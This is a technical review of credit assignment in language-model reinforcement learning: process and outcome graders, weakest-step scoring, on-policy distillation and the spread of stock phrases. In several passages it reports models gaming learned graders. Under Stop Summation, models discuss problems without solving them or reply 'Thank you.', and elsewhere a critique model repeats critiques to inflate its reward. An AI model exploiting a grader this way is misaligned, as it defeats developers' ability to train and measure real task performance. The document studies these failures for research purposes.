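*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on school arithmetic, using a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. For process supervision, the researchers had the model imitate written solutions or trained a grader on human labels for 9,856 steps. Outcome supervision used only the final answers. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a grader. People also checked the reasoning in solutions that had the right answer.

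| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
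| Imitation of written solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision produced right answers nearly as often, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. The figures for reasoning are rough. The 12.4 percent, for example, would be 2.1 percent if both raters had to find an error and 22.8 percent if one was enough.

The last two rows compare the graders most directly, and the difference is small. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the grader trained on outcomes made predictions that agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Presumably it had learned to predict failure by recognising mistakes. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore came from imitating good solutions and using a learned grader of either kind, and labelling the steps added rather little.

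Step labels made more difference on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, written by a version of GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, a grader picked one of 1,860 solutions. The step-trained grader picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, the outcome-trained grader for 72.4 percent, and a majority vote for 69.6 percent. The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical training data, using the large step-trained grader in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still gave better results at every amount of data.

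Lightman and colleagues used their grader only to choose among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning, so the model had no opportunity to adapt to the grader's weaknesses. They scored a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the steps' probabilities. This discourages padding. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being correct, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with twenty scores 0.67.

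### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampled continuations. A model finished the solution several times from the end of each step, and the researchers labelled the step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Using the share of continuations that reached it instead made little difference to the resulting grader. VinePPO later used similar continuations to estimate values during training.

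With four continuations per step, the labels matched the researchers' own judgement on 86 percent of 160 steps. More continuations lowered the match rate, because a model can recover from a bad step. After the wrong subtraction in the earlier ticket example, the model still had a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. With eight it is 57 percent, so the mistake would get a good label more often than not.

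The labels were still useful. PPO with a reward after every step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on school arithmetic and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems. With an outcome-trained reward model instead, the Mistral model reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

The process reward model in *Math-Shepherd* is in effect a value function, because its labels describe how promising a step is, not whether it is sound. PPO gives a step credit for the change in the estimated chance of success, whereas *Math-Shepherd* rewards every step that looks promising. If the language model has a 60 percent chance of success after a stock opening line, at least one of eight continuations will almost certainly succeed, so the line gets a good label and can receive a reward even though it contributed nothing.

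### When step scores are added up

Reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards in a response, which favours responses with many easy steps. If a grader gives each sound step 0.9 and each wrong step −0.7, a right solution in four steps scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Ten harmless remarks followed by a wrong answer score 10 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 8.3.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed this kind of failure when they trained Qwen models on mathematics. The table shows one of their examples, a nine-step response with a wrong answer. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, before any baseline is subtracted.

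| Step | Grader's score | Credit from adding scores | Credit from the weakest-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discussion | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Discussion | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Discussion | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Solution | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Solution, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Solution | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Solution, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
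| 8. Solution, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Solution, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The grader located the errors sensibly, but adding the scores made the discussion more likely and every attempt at a solution less likely. The model learned to raise its reward by discussing problems without solving them. Training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

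In this case, finer credit directly produced an empty style of writing. Noise played no part, and neither did a chance correlation between the discussion and right answers, since the response was wrong. Uniform credit from an answer checker would have discouraged all nine steps.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

The remedy in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, is to judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step, since a single error can ruin it. In the strict version, every step up to and including the weakest gets that step's score, and later steps get nothing. The software uses a smoother version, which replaces each score $r_i$ with

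$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, and as $T$ approaches zero only the lowest counts. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$ so that the numbers are easy to follow, but in training $T$ was 0.1.

Padding a response doesn't help under this rule, because ten harmless remarks with scores of 0.9 leave a minimum of −0.7 unchanged. On average, the strict rule also neither encourages nor discourages a stock phrase that never has the lowest score and doesn't affect the other steps. Credit is still coarse, because an opening line gets the same amount as everything else up to the weakest step.

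With the weakest-step rule and no answer checker, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone. Training with step scores also needed only about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that last gain came from one competition, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Without that competition, the three averages are 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0. The mixture also did better on the other two models trained.

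The rule delayed exploitation of the grader but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates without checked answers, the step scores kept rising while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The model had begun answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. It gave these stock phrases high scores, which caused them to spread. A response with one harmless step also has no weaker step to lower its minimum score.

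Other graders have failed in similar ways. *Stop Summation* also describes a run in which long, repetitive responses began to reach right answers. The checker rewarded them, but the step grader's training data contained no such repetition, and the run collapsed within five updates. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process rewards for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. To fix this, the researchers told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

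*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step graders with programs that check each step against a stated contract. These programs don't give a step credit for sounding careful, but they work only where developers can specify in advance what makes a step valid.

### How much harder is learning from outcomes?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally much harder than learning from step labels. This weakens a common argument for collecting step labels, which is that a single score for a long response contains so little information.

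Their method turns outcome data into step data. Suppose you have $n$ finished responses of $H$ steps each, and you know only the total reward $R$ of each one. You can look for a function $\hat r$ that scores single steps so that the scores add up to the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{responses}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

Errors in the function's scores for parts of a response can be detected from the totals if many responses pass through the same intermediate point. Different beginnings are then combined with different endings, so errors that vary on either side of that point can't cancel in every combination, and some totals come out wrong. Errors that always cancel, such as overrating every beginning by 0.3 and underrating every ending by 0.3, don't change the totals, but they are harmless.

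For a new policy, the difference between its true average reward and the average under $\hat r$ is then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy is likelier than the old one to reach any particular situation and take any particular step there. Earlier analyses of outcome data needed the same ratio for entire responses, which can be exponentially larger. Learning from step labels also depends on $C$, so the two kinds of supervision differ at most by a power of $H$.

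Because the bound contains $H^{3/2}$, ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many responses for the same guarantee. The proof also assumes that the responses were collected beforehand, whereas PPO and GRPO generate new ones throughout training. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle for language models. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position in a board game, but each state in a text contains every earlier token, so only one sequence leads to it. As the paper notes in its discussion of DPO, covering single steps then amounts to covering whole responses. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more likely, $C$ is already 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Step labels have the same problem, so the equivalence still holds, but the guarantee becomes very weak for both kinds of label.

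The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. That isn't true when the step rewards measure soundness and a false step leads to a right answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with Uesato and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of supervision gave similar answers but different reasoning. Anyone who wants sound reasoning has to measure it somehow, though step labels may not be needed if only right answers matter.

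A second theorem in the same paper shows that developers who can sample continuations can use exact advantages as step rewards. The best policy under these rewards is also the best under the original reward, whichever policy writes the continuations, because the advantages add up on average to the final reward minus a constant. Using the expected rewards after each step, the $Q$ values, can favor a worse policy. The paper constructs a case in which the best policy under summed $Q$ values falls short by at least a third of the maximum reward.

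The ticket problem shows how this could reward stock phrases. Suppose the chance of success is 60 percent at the start, and three useful steps raise it to 70, 90 and 100 percent. The $Q$ values of these steps add up to 2.6. Five stock phrases at the beginning, each leaving the chance at 60 percent, would add another 3.0. The advantages add up to 0.4 with or without those phrases.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step graders

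*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on that reasoning model, lists process reward models, which grade each step of a response, among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found such graders good at ranking finished responses, and cautioned that its failures didn't prove the approach unworkable.

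Researchers are still interested in judging the process. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer hard science questions by guessing and then verifying the guess when the question calls for a derivation. It conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage this, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a proof, and it suggests penalising the method as well. Researchers are also building step graders, such as *BioPRM* (2026) for biology lab protocols, for specialised fields.

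Leading open models of 2026, however, mostly get their token-level feedback from teacher models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained with on-policy distillation from several teachers, and Lambert adds Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. According to *UI-MOPD* (2026), this distillation was the last stage of training for MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, while for Nemotron-Cascade 2 it came between stages of reinforcement learning, to recover skills that the previous stage had damaged. Step graders may still be used to train the teachers, but distilling the teachers into one model doesn't require one.

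### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads what the student wrote and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student never has to imitate text that it wouldn't have written, which was the weakness of training on a fixed set of the teacher's responses. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) treats the method as reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every token. In its basic form, that advantage is

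$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A token's score is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. On average, the update reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher.

This method locates mistakes well. Suppose the student gives a 30 percent probability to the wrong price of 20 dollars in the ticket problem, and the teacher gives it 1 percent. The token scores log(0.01/0.30) = −3.4. The next lines follow correctly from the wrong price, so the teacher and student probably give them similar probabilities, and their scores are close to zero. An opening line that both models are equally likely to write also scores zero. The method doesn't require anyone to define steps, label them or sample continuations.

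The results on capability are strong. *MOPD* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student with a separate teacher for each domain. In every domain, the student closed 91 to 95 percent of the gap to that domain's teacher. On a combined, normalised score, it scored 5.5 points higher than the next-best way of merging the skills. The alternatives were reinforcement learning on all domains at once or one after another, training on text the teachers had written, and averaging the models' weights. MiMo-V2-Flash matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most domains.

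Learning from a teacher, where one exists, also did better in older results. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6 percent after learning to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used ordinary imitation of finished text rather than on-policy distillation, and neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

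### What happens to the teacher's stock phrases

The teacher's score for a token depends on how the teacher writes, whether or not the token is useful. Suppose a teacher ends 80 percent of its medical answers with a disclaimer and the student does so 20 percent of the time. When the student writes the disclaimer, that choice gets log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, and when it stops without one, it gets −1.39. The expected push on the disclaimer's log-odds is

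$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.39 + 1.39) \approx +0.44$$

and it stays positive until the student also reaches 80 percent. With uniform credit from a checker that ignores disclaimers, the expected push would have been zero. Distillation therefore gives a precise, low-noise signal to copy the habit. The same signal removes a habit that the student has and the teacher lacks.

When a student can't copy its teacher exactly, on-policy distillation may make the teacher's common phrases more common and its rare phrases rarer. Suppose the teacher adds a disclaimer to 99 percent of answers about drugs and 40 percent of answers about diet, but the student can't tell the two kinds of question apart, so it has to use one rate for both. If the questions are equally common, imitating the teacher's written answers leads to the average rate, about 70 percent. On-policy distillation averages the log-odds instead,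 which gives 89 percent. For a phrase that the teacher uses 1 percent of the time in one case and 60 percent in the other, imitation leads to about 30 percent and on-policy distillation to 11 percent.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this tendency in a 250-billion-parameter model that learned from twelve specialists. Distillation concentrated the student on the teacher's high-confidence continuations, and the student's entropy shrank without collapsing. The developers wanted this effect for transferring skills. But the later words of a stock phrase are also high-confidence continuations, and the method doesn't distinguish them from the steps of a reliable calculation. Whether it makes clichés more common is an open question, because the reported results cover capability and training stability, not phrase counts.

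Using several teachers doesn't necessarily help. *MOPD* found that training was stable only when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. If all of them inherited a phrase from that model, its advantage is near zero on all prompts, so distillation barely changes how often the student uses it. If only the mathematics teacher learned the phrase, distillation trains the student to use it on mathematics prompts. Because the student uses the same weights for everything, the phrase could then spread to other prompts, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did.

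Some recent variants compare the teacher's signal with other evidence. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has several teachers assess the same text and uses their agreement to decide how much credit each token gets. This might weaken a bias that only one teacher has, but not one they share. The method in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) checks the student's answers to find the domains where the student still lags behind its teachers, and adjusts the strength of distillation there. If the teacher's score favours a disclaimer, this adjustment changes only how fast the disclaimer spreads. The paper also describes SPOT, which has the student continue from a given point, checks the results and uses them to correct the teacher's targets for single tokens. SPOT comes closer to measuring whether a token helps, but it requires sampling continuations again.

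## Whether finer credit removes unearned habits

Finer credit should remove some causes of unearned habits, but it may make others worse. If a phrase became common by luck, crediting each token only for its own effect should help. But if the grader favours the phrase, the same method credits the phrase directly for the extra reward. Nobody seems to have tested this by counting stock phrases, so the evidence comes from experiments on formatting, templates and admissions of failure.

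### What exact credit would change

If training gave every token its exact advantage, a phrase that doesn't affect the reward would have an advantage of zero in every response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes GRPO for reinforcing "irrelevant preamble and filler" as much as the step that solved the problem. Exact credit would remove these noisy updates to filler, although they already cancel out on average.

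Exact credit would also remove most biases of the update rule. Dividing by length, clipping and using old responses all change the weight on a token's advantage, but a neutral phrase would have an advantage of zero, so the weight would have no effect. With preference pairs written by other models, uniform credit can steadily spread a disclaimer that the judge ignored, and exact credit would prevent this too.

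Finer credit would reduce interference between tokens but not eliminate it. Filler tokens would no longer affect each other's probabilities, but the updates for useful steps would still change weights that the model also uses for stock phrases.

Finer credit would not remove a habit that became more common because the mix of answers changed, as in the earlier disclaimer example. It would also not remove a phrase the model copied from example responses, since the reward doesn't discourage it.

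A model can learn a grader-favoured phrase faster with finer credit, which removes the noise that hides the phrase's effect on the score. Suppose a hedge adds 0.3 to the score, half of all responses contain it, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score gap between responses with and without the hedge reaches twice its standard error only after about 180 responses. A method that scores each response both with and without the hedge measures the 0.3 difference immediately.

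### Sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

The most direct evidence comes from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models on several rewards at once in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. A database query, for example, could earn one reward for using the required format, another for running without an error, and a third for returning the right result. Their baseline, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within a group of responses and adds up the advantages, but still gives every token in a response the same total. Their method, MRTPO, starts from the same advantages but divides each one among the tokens relevant to that reward.

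To find those tokens, the model rereads its own response after two different prompts. One prompt includes the information behind every reward, such as the required format, the database's error message and the correct query. The other leaves out the information behind one reward. At each token, the software measures the distance $q_t$ between the model's two predictions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. It then multiplies that reward's advantage by

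$$w_t = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average distance over the response. A token with five times the average distance gets a weight of 3, and a token with no distance gets 0.5. A neutral phrase therefore keeps at least half of its uniform credit.

These are average scores, in percent, on each group of tests:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
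| Database queries, 7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions, 4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions, 7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Tool calls, 1.5B | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Tool calls, 3B | 81.8 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

The gains depend on which tokens get the credit. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each response, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on database queries fell to 71.0, slightly below GDPO's.

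The effect on format was much larger. After 10 training steps on tool calls, the smaller model produced the required format in 97 percent of test cases with MRTPO, against 2 percent with GDPO and 4 percent with GRPO. Format depends on a few tags, so it benefits most from credit aimed at them. When a grader prefers a stock phrase, the reward also depends on a few tokens, so finer credit would probably teach the phrase quickly too.

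Some of the training prompts come close to testing whether finer credit removes unearned habits, because they require the response to end with a fixed phrase, such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" They are not a full test, because the user had asked for the phrase. In one model's responses, such endings made up 4 percent of the tokens but 40 percent of the distance for that requirement. By the formula, each of their tokens gets about five times the uniform credit, before a cap limits large shifts. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient training also makes it easier to optimise a badly specified reward.

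However, MRTPO needs the grader's criterion in words, so it couldn't locate a preference for hedges that a reward model had learned without anyone noticing. The researchers also didn't test rewards from language model judges. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) describes a related method that adds credit to any token that a written rubric makes more likely. If a rubric calls for caution and triples the probability of a hedge's first word, that word gains $\alpha \log 3$, or 0.11 when the method's strength $\alpha$ is 0.1, even if the response failed.

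For content, the clearest sign of less filler is that the 3-billion-parameter model's responses to database questions were 40 percent shorter than with GDPO. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to giving less credit to reasoning that doesn't affect the query. That explanation is uncertain, because they didn't count phrases and giving neutral text less credit doesn't by itself make it rarer on average.

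### Less credit for generic templates

TTIQ, the method in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, targets generic templates more directly. It trains a model to answer questions about images without using correct answers. For each token in a response, TTIQ measures how much the token's probability falls when the image is blanked out and, separately, when the question is hidden. It ranks the tokens on each measure from 0 to 1 and calls the lower of a token's two ranks $g$. In responses with a positive advantage, each token gets a weight of $0.2 + 0.8g$, rescaled to average 1, while tokens in responses with a negative advantage are all weighted equally.

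This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.40 to 57.14 percent without changing the reward. The paper doesn't report how often templates appeared before or after.

TTIQ would probably make them rarer, but by penalising them. Suppose a model starts with "Based on the image" half the time and otherwise starts with the answer, and both openings are equally likely to lead to an advantage of +1 or −1. If the template has a weight of 0.4 and the answer's first word 1.6, the expected push on the template is

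$$0.5 \times \big(0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.5\big) = -0.15$$

Exact credit would give the template zero. A push against the template helps if the template is useless, but it would also discourage advice to see a doctor when that advice doesn't depend on the details of the image.

Related methods define useful tokens differently. For questions about several images, *ASTERISM* (2026) moves credit towards tokens that no single image explains. *Anchoring What Matters* (2026) scales credit by how much the image supports a token, without making positive credit negative. Neither criterion measures whether a phrase helps the reader.

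Experiments with TTRV, the baseline for TTIQ, also show that a reward can easily change the form of a model's answers without changing their content. TTRV rewards the answers that a model gives most often. In 72.3 percent of the 4,131 cases where an answer newly matched the reference, the earlier response had already contained the right answer in different words. Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.36 points, but the share of responses that contained the right answer fell by 0.41 points.

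### A polite phrase that the reward ignored

*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) compares response length, though not phrase counts, under uniform and token-level credit. After 200 steps, responses averaged about 800 tokens with GRPO and about 620 with the paper's token-level method, although the training rewards were nearly the same.

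Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study of wording, in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They taught a small Qwen model to begin about half of its responses with "Thanks for the question.", whether or not the answer was right. They then trained it with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only right answers and applying no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Over 20 runs, the share of responses with the phrase went from 49 percent to anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

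This is strong evidence that chance can establish or eliminate a stock phrase under uniform credit, as Skinner's explanation of the pigeons would predict. It doesn't show that finer credit would prevent this. The researchers did change the credit for another of the model's habits, admitting that it had failed to solve a puzzle. These admissions normally got blame because they appeared in failed responses. In three pairs of runs, shielding them from blame raised their rate by an average of 19 percentage points.

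That rise doesn't prove that uniform credit had been suppressing admissions. Suppose that after a failed attempt the model admits failure 60 percent of the time and otherwise stops, with an advantage of −1 either way. Under uniform credit, the expected push on admitting failure is zero. If the shield removes blame only from admissions, the push becomes $0.4 \times 0.6 = +0.24$. Shielding only admissions therefore rewards them in effect, even if they had no disadvantage before.

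In follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs of runs, shielding admissions didn't reliably reduce the differences between runs. Removing the blame for failure altogether didn't eliminate them and lowered performance on the puzzles. Much of the variation seems to come from updates to the reasoning before the admission. A penalty for moving away from the starting model roughly halved the variation when it applied only to that reasoning, but had no detectable effect when it applied only around the admission. Finer credit would therefore have to reduce noise throughout the response, not just in the admission.

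The penalty is itself a remedy. Applying it to all tokens of failed, correctly formatted responses cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points in the small model, and from 28 to 9 in a 7-billion-parameter model. As a result, the small model solved fewer puzzles, while the larger one solved slightly more. Such a penalty preserves the starting model's habits, including any that developers want to remove.

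### Repairing the grader

When the grader favours a phrase, the obvious remedy is to change the grader. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with reward models. They took pairs of responses in which neither had a trait such as jargon, rewrote the rejected response to add the trait, and trained the reward model to prefer the original winner.

The reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the training overcorrected. The added trait always appeared in the losing response, so the reward model could learn to penalize the trait, which should have had no effect on the score. The researchers didn't train a language model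 with the corrected reward models, so the effect on its writing is unknown.

Training a reward model on pairs that differ only in the phrase, and are labelled as ties, would teach it more directly to ignore the phrase. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties slightly differently. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them equal. Training then penalises the reward model if it prefers one answer for its bullet points.

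*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates, inside the reward model, traits that should affect the score from those that shouldn't. When the researchers planted a flattering phrase in the training data, the model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 on unfamiliar data.

New preference pairs can also introduce new biases. In the control data from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the preferred responses were 29 percent longer than the rejected ones and had 37 percent more hedges, and training on this data made a reward model more sensitive to hedging. Repairing a reward model with new pairs therefore requires responses that differ only in the trait being corrected.

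### Penalising phrases, length and repetition

Developers can also leave the grader's biases in place and subtract a penalty from the score when the phrase appears. In the earlier example, where a lead of 0.1 in the score multiplied a phrase's odds by 7.4, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the effect, and a penalty of 0.2 would make the odds 7.4 times lower than at the start. If developers want to discourage only overuse, they can penalize the phrase only after a certain number of uses, as in the image-caption reward that allows a few hedges.

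A length penalty needs no list of phrases, but it works poorly on short phrases. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proposes a narrower version that penalises only the tokens it classifies as redundant, and only when a correct response exceeds its length budget. If a response has 600 tokens and a budget of 500, each redundant token gets a penalty proportional to 100/600. Finer credit helps here because it applies the penalty to the text that should be shortened, though the result depends on the classification.

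A mild penalty may do almost nothing. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a penalty that was 10 percent higher for repeated reasoning than for other text. Accuracy was 0.3 points lower than the baseline and responses were about 10 tokens shorter, both small enough differences to be noise. The penalty also covered repetition within a response, but a stock phrase can be tiresome even if it appears only once in each of hundreds of responses.

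### Removing phrases directly

If a model copied a phrase from its training examples, editing the examples may be enough to remove the habit. The open model Tülu 3 tends to end certain mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct". *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on the same kind of data without the phrase never used it. OpenAI also filtered creature words from its training data.

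*Antislop* offers two ways to suppress a phrase, whatever its cause. The first works while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The ban can be partial, so "tapestry" still appears in an essay about tapestries if there is no good alternative. In tests with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, a full ban removed every listed phrase and slightly improved writing quality as scored by a language model. But going back so often reduced writing speed by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and 96 percent with 8,000.

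The second method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the model by training it on the text up to where a banned phrase began. The training lowers the score of the phrase's first token and raises the scores of several alternatives. Once an alternative outscores that first token by a set margin, it no longer contributes to the training signal. Further penalties keep all other tokens close to their original scores.

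The table compares FTPO with DPO on the same data, using Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Diversity measures the variety of words, scaled so that the original model scores 100. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
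| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did less damage than DPO, but precise credit doesn't explain the difference, because both methods trained on single tokens. FTPO's safeguards probably matter more. Without the margin rule, FTPO removed 98 percent of the phrases, but writing quality collapsed to 19.6. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its last layer, which removed 66 percent of the phrases.

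These tests used creative writing, and language models judged its quality. They don't show whether the phrases would return after more reinforcement learning. If the reward model still gives higher scores to responses that contain a phrase, further training with it would presumably bring the phrase back.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could test the effect of coarse credit by training copies of one small model on the same prompts, with the same grader, and changing only how they divide the credit among tokens. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides a suitable template. Its four training runs used the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differed only in their rewards. One run used random rewards as a control.

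The model should start with some stock phrases at known rates. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) sets such a rate by teaching a model to produce a chosen quotation 20 percent of the time and other quotations the rest. The experiment could plant a polite opening and a closing disclaimer the same way, and also track a hedge the model already used. Planted phrases may behave unusually. In runs where Kou and colleagues saw a planted "Wait" disappear, the neutral word "Next" became 4.8 times as common.

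Half of the runs would use uniform credit. The others would estimate each token's advantage from sampled continuations rather than from a learned value function, which could introduce its own bias. In each half, some runs would use a checker that ignores the phrases, and others would add a small bonus for one phrase to the same checker. A further set could shuffle the token-level credit within each response, as Zhai and colleagues did, to test whether its placement matters.

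Each condition needs many runs. If a phrase's final rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, as the rate of admissions of failure did, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 27 points. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 6 points, which is enough to detect a shift of about 12 points.

The researchers would save texts from the starting model, cut them just before the phrase could begin, and measure the phrase's probability there before and after training, so that changes in the mix of answers don't affect the result. They would do this separately for right and wrong answers. They would also need to count variants of the phrase. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) groups expressions such as "wait", "hold on" and "hmm" into one detector, so swapping one for another doesn't look like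 losing the habit. Comparing models at equal accuracy would also help, because finer credit may just train the model faster.

Another grader would rate the responses with the phrase deleted, to show whether the rest had improved. An opening phrase would also need the resampling test. Readers could then compare versions with and without the phrase to judge whether the phrase itself was useful.

The main explanations predict different results:

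| Explanation | Phrase rate after the same preceding text | Effect of token-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Rises in some runs and falls in others | Runs differ less |
| Bias from uniform credit | Rises on average, even with the checker that ignores the phrase | The rise shrinks or disappears |
| The grader's bonus | Rises only when the phrase earns the bonus | The rise remains and may come sooner |
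| A changed mix of answers | Stays the same while the overall rate rises | No difference at equal accuracy |
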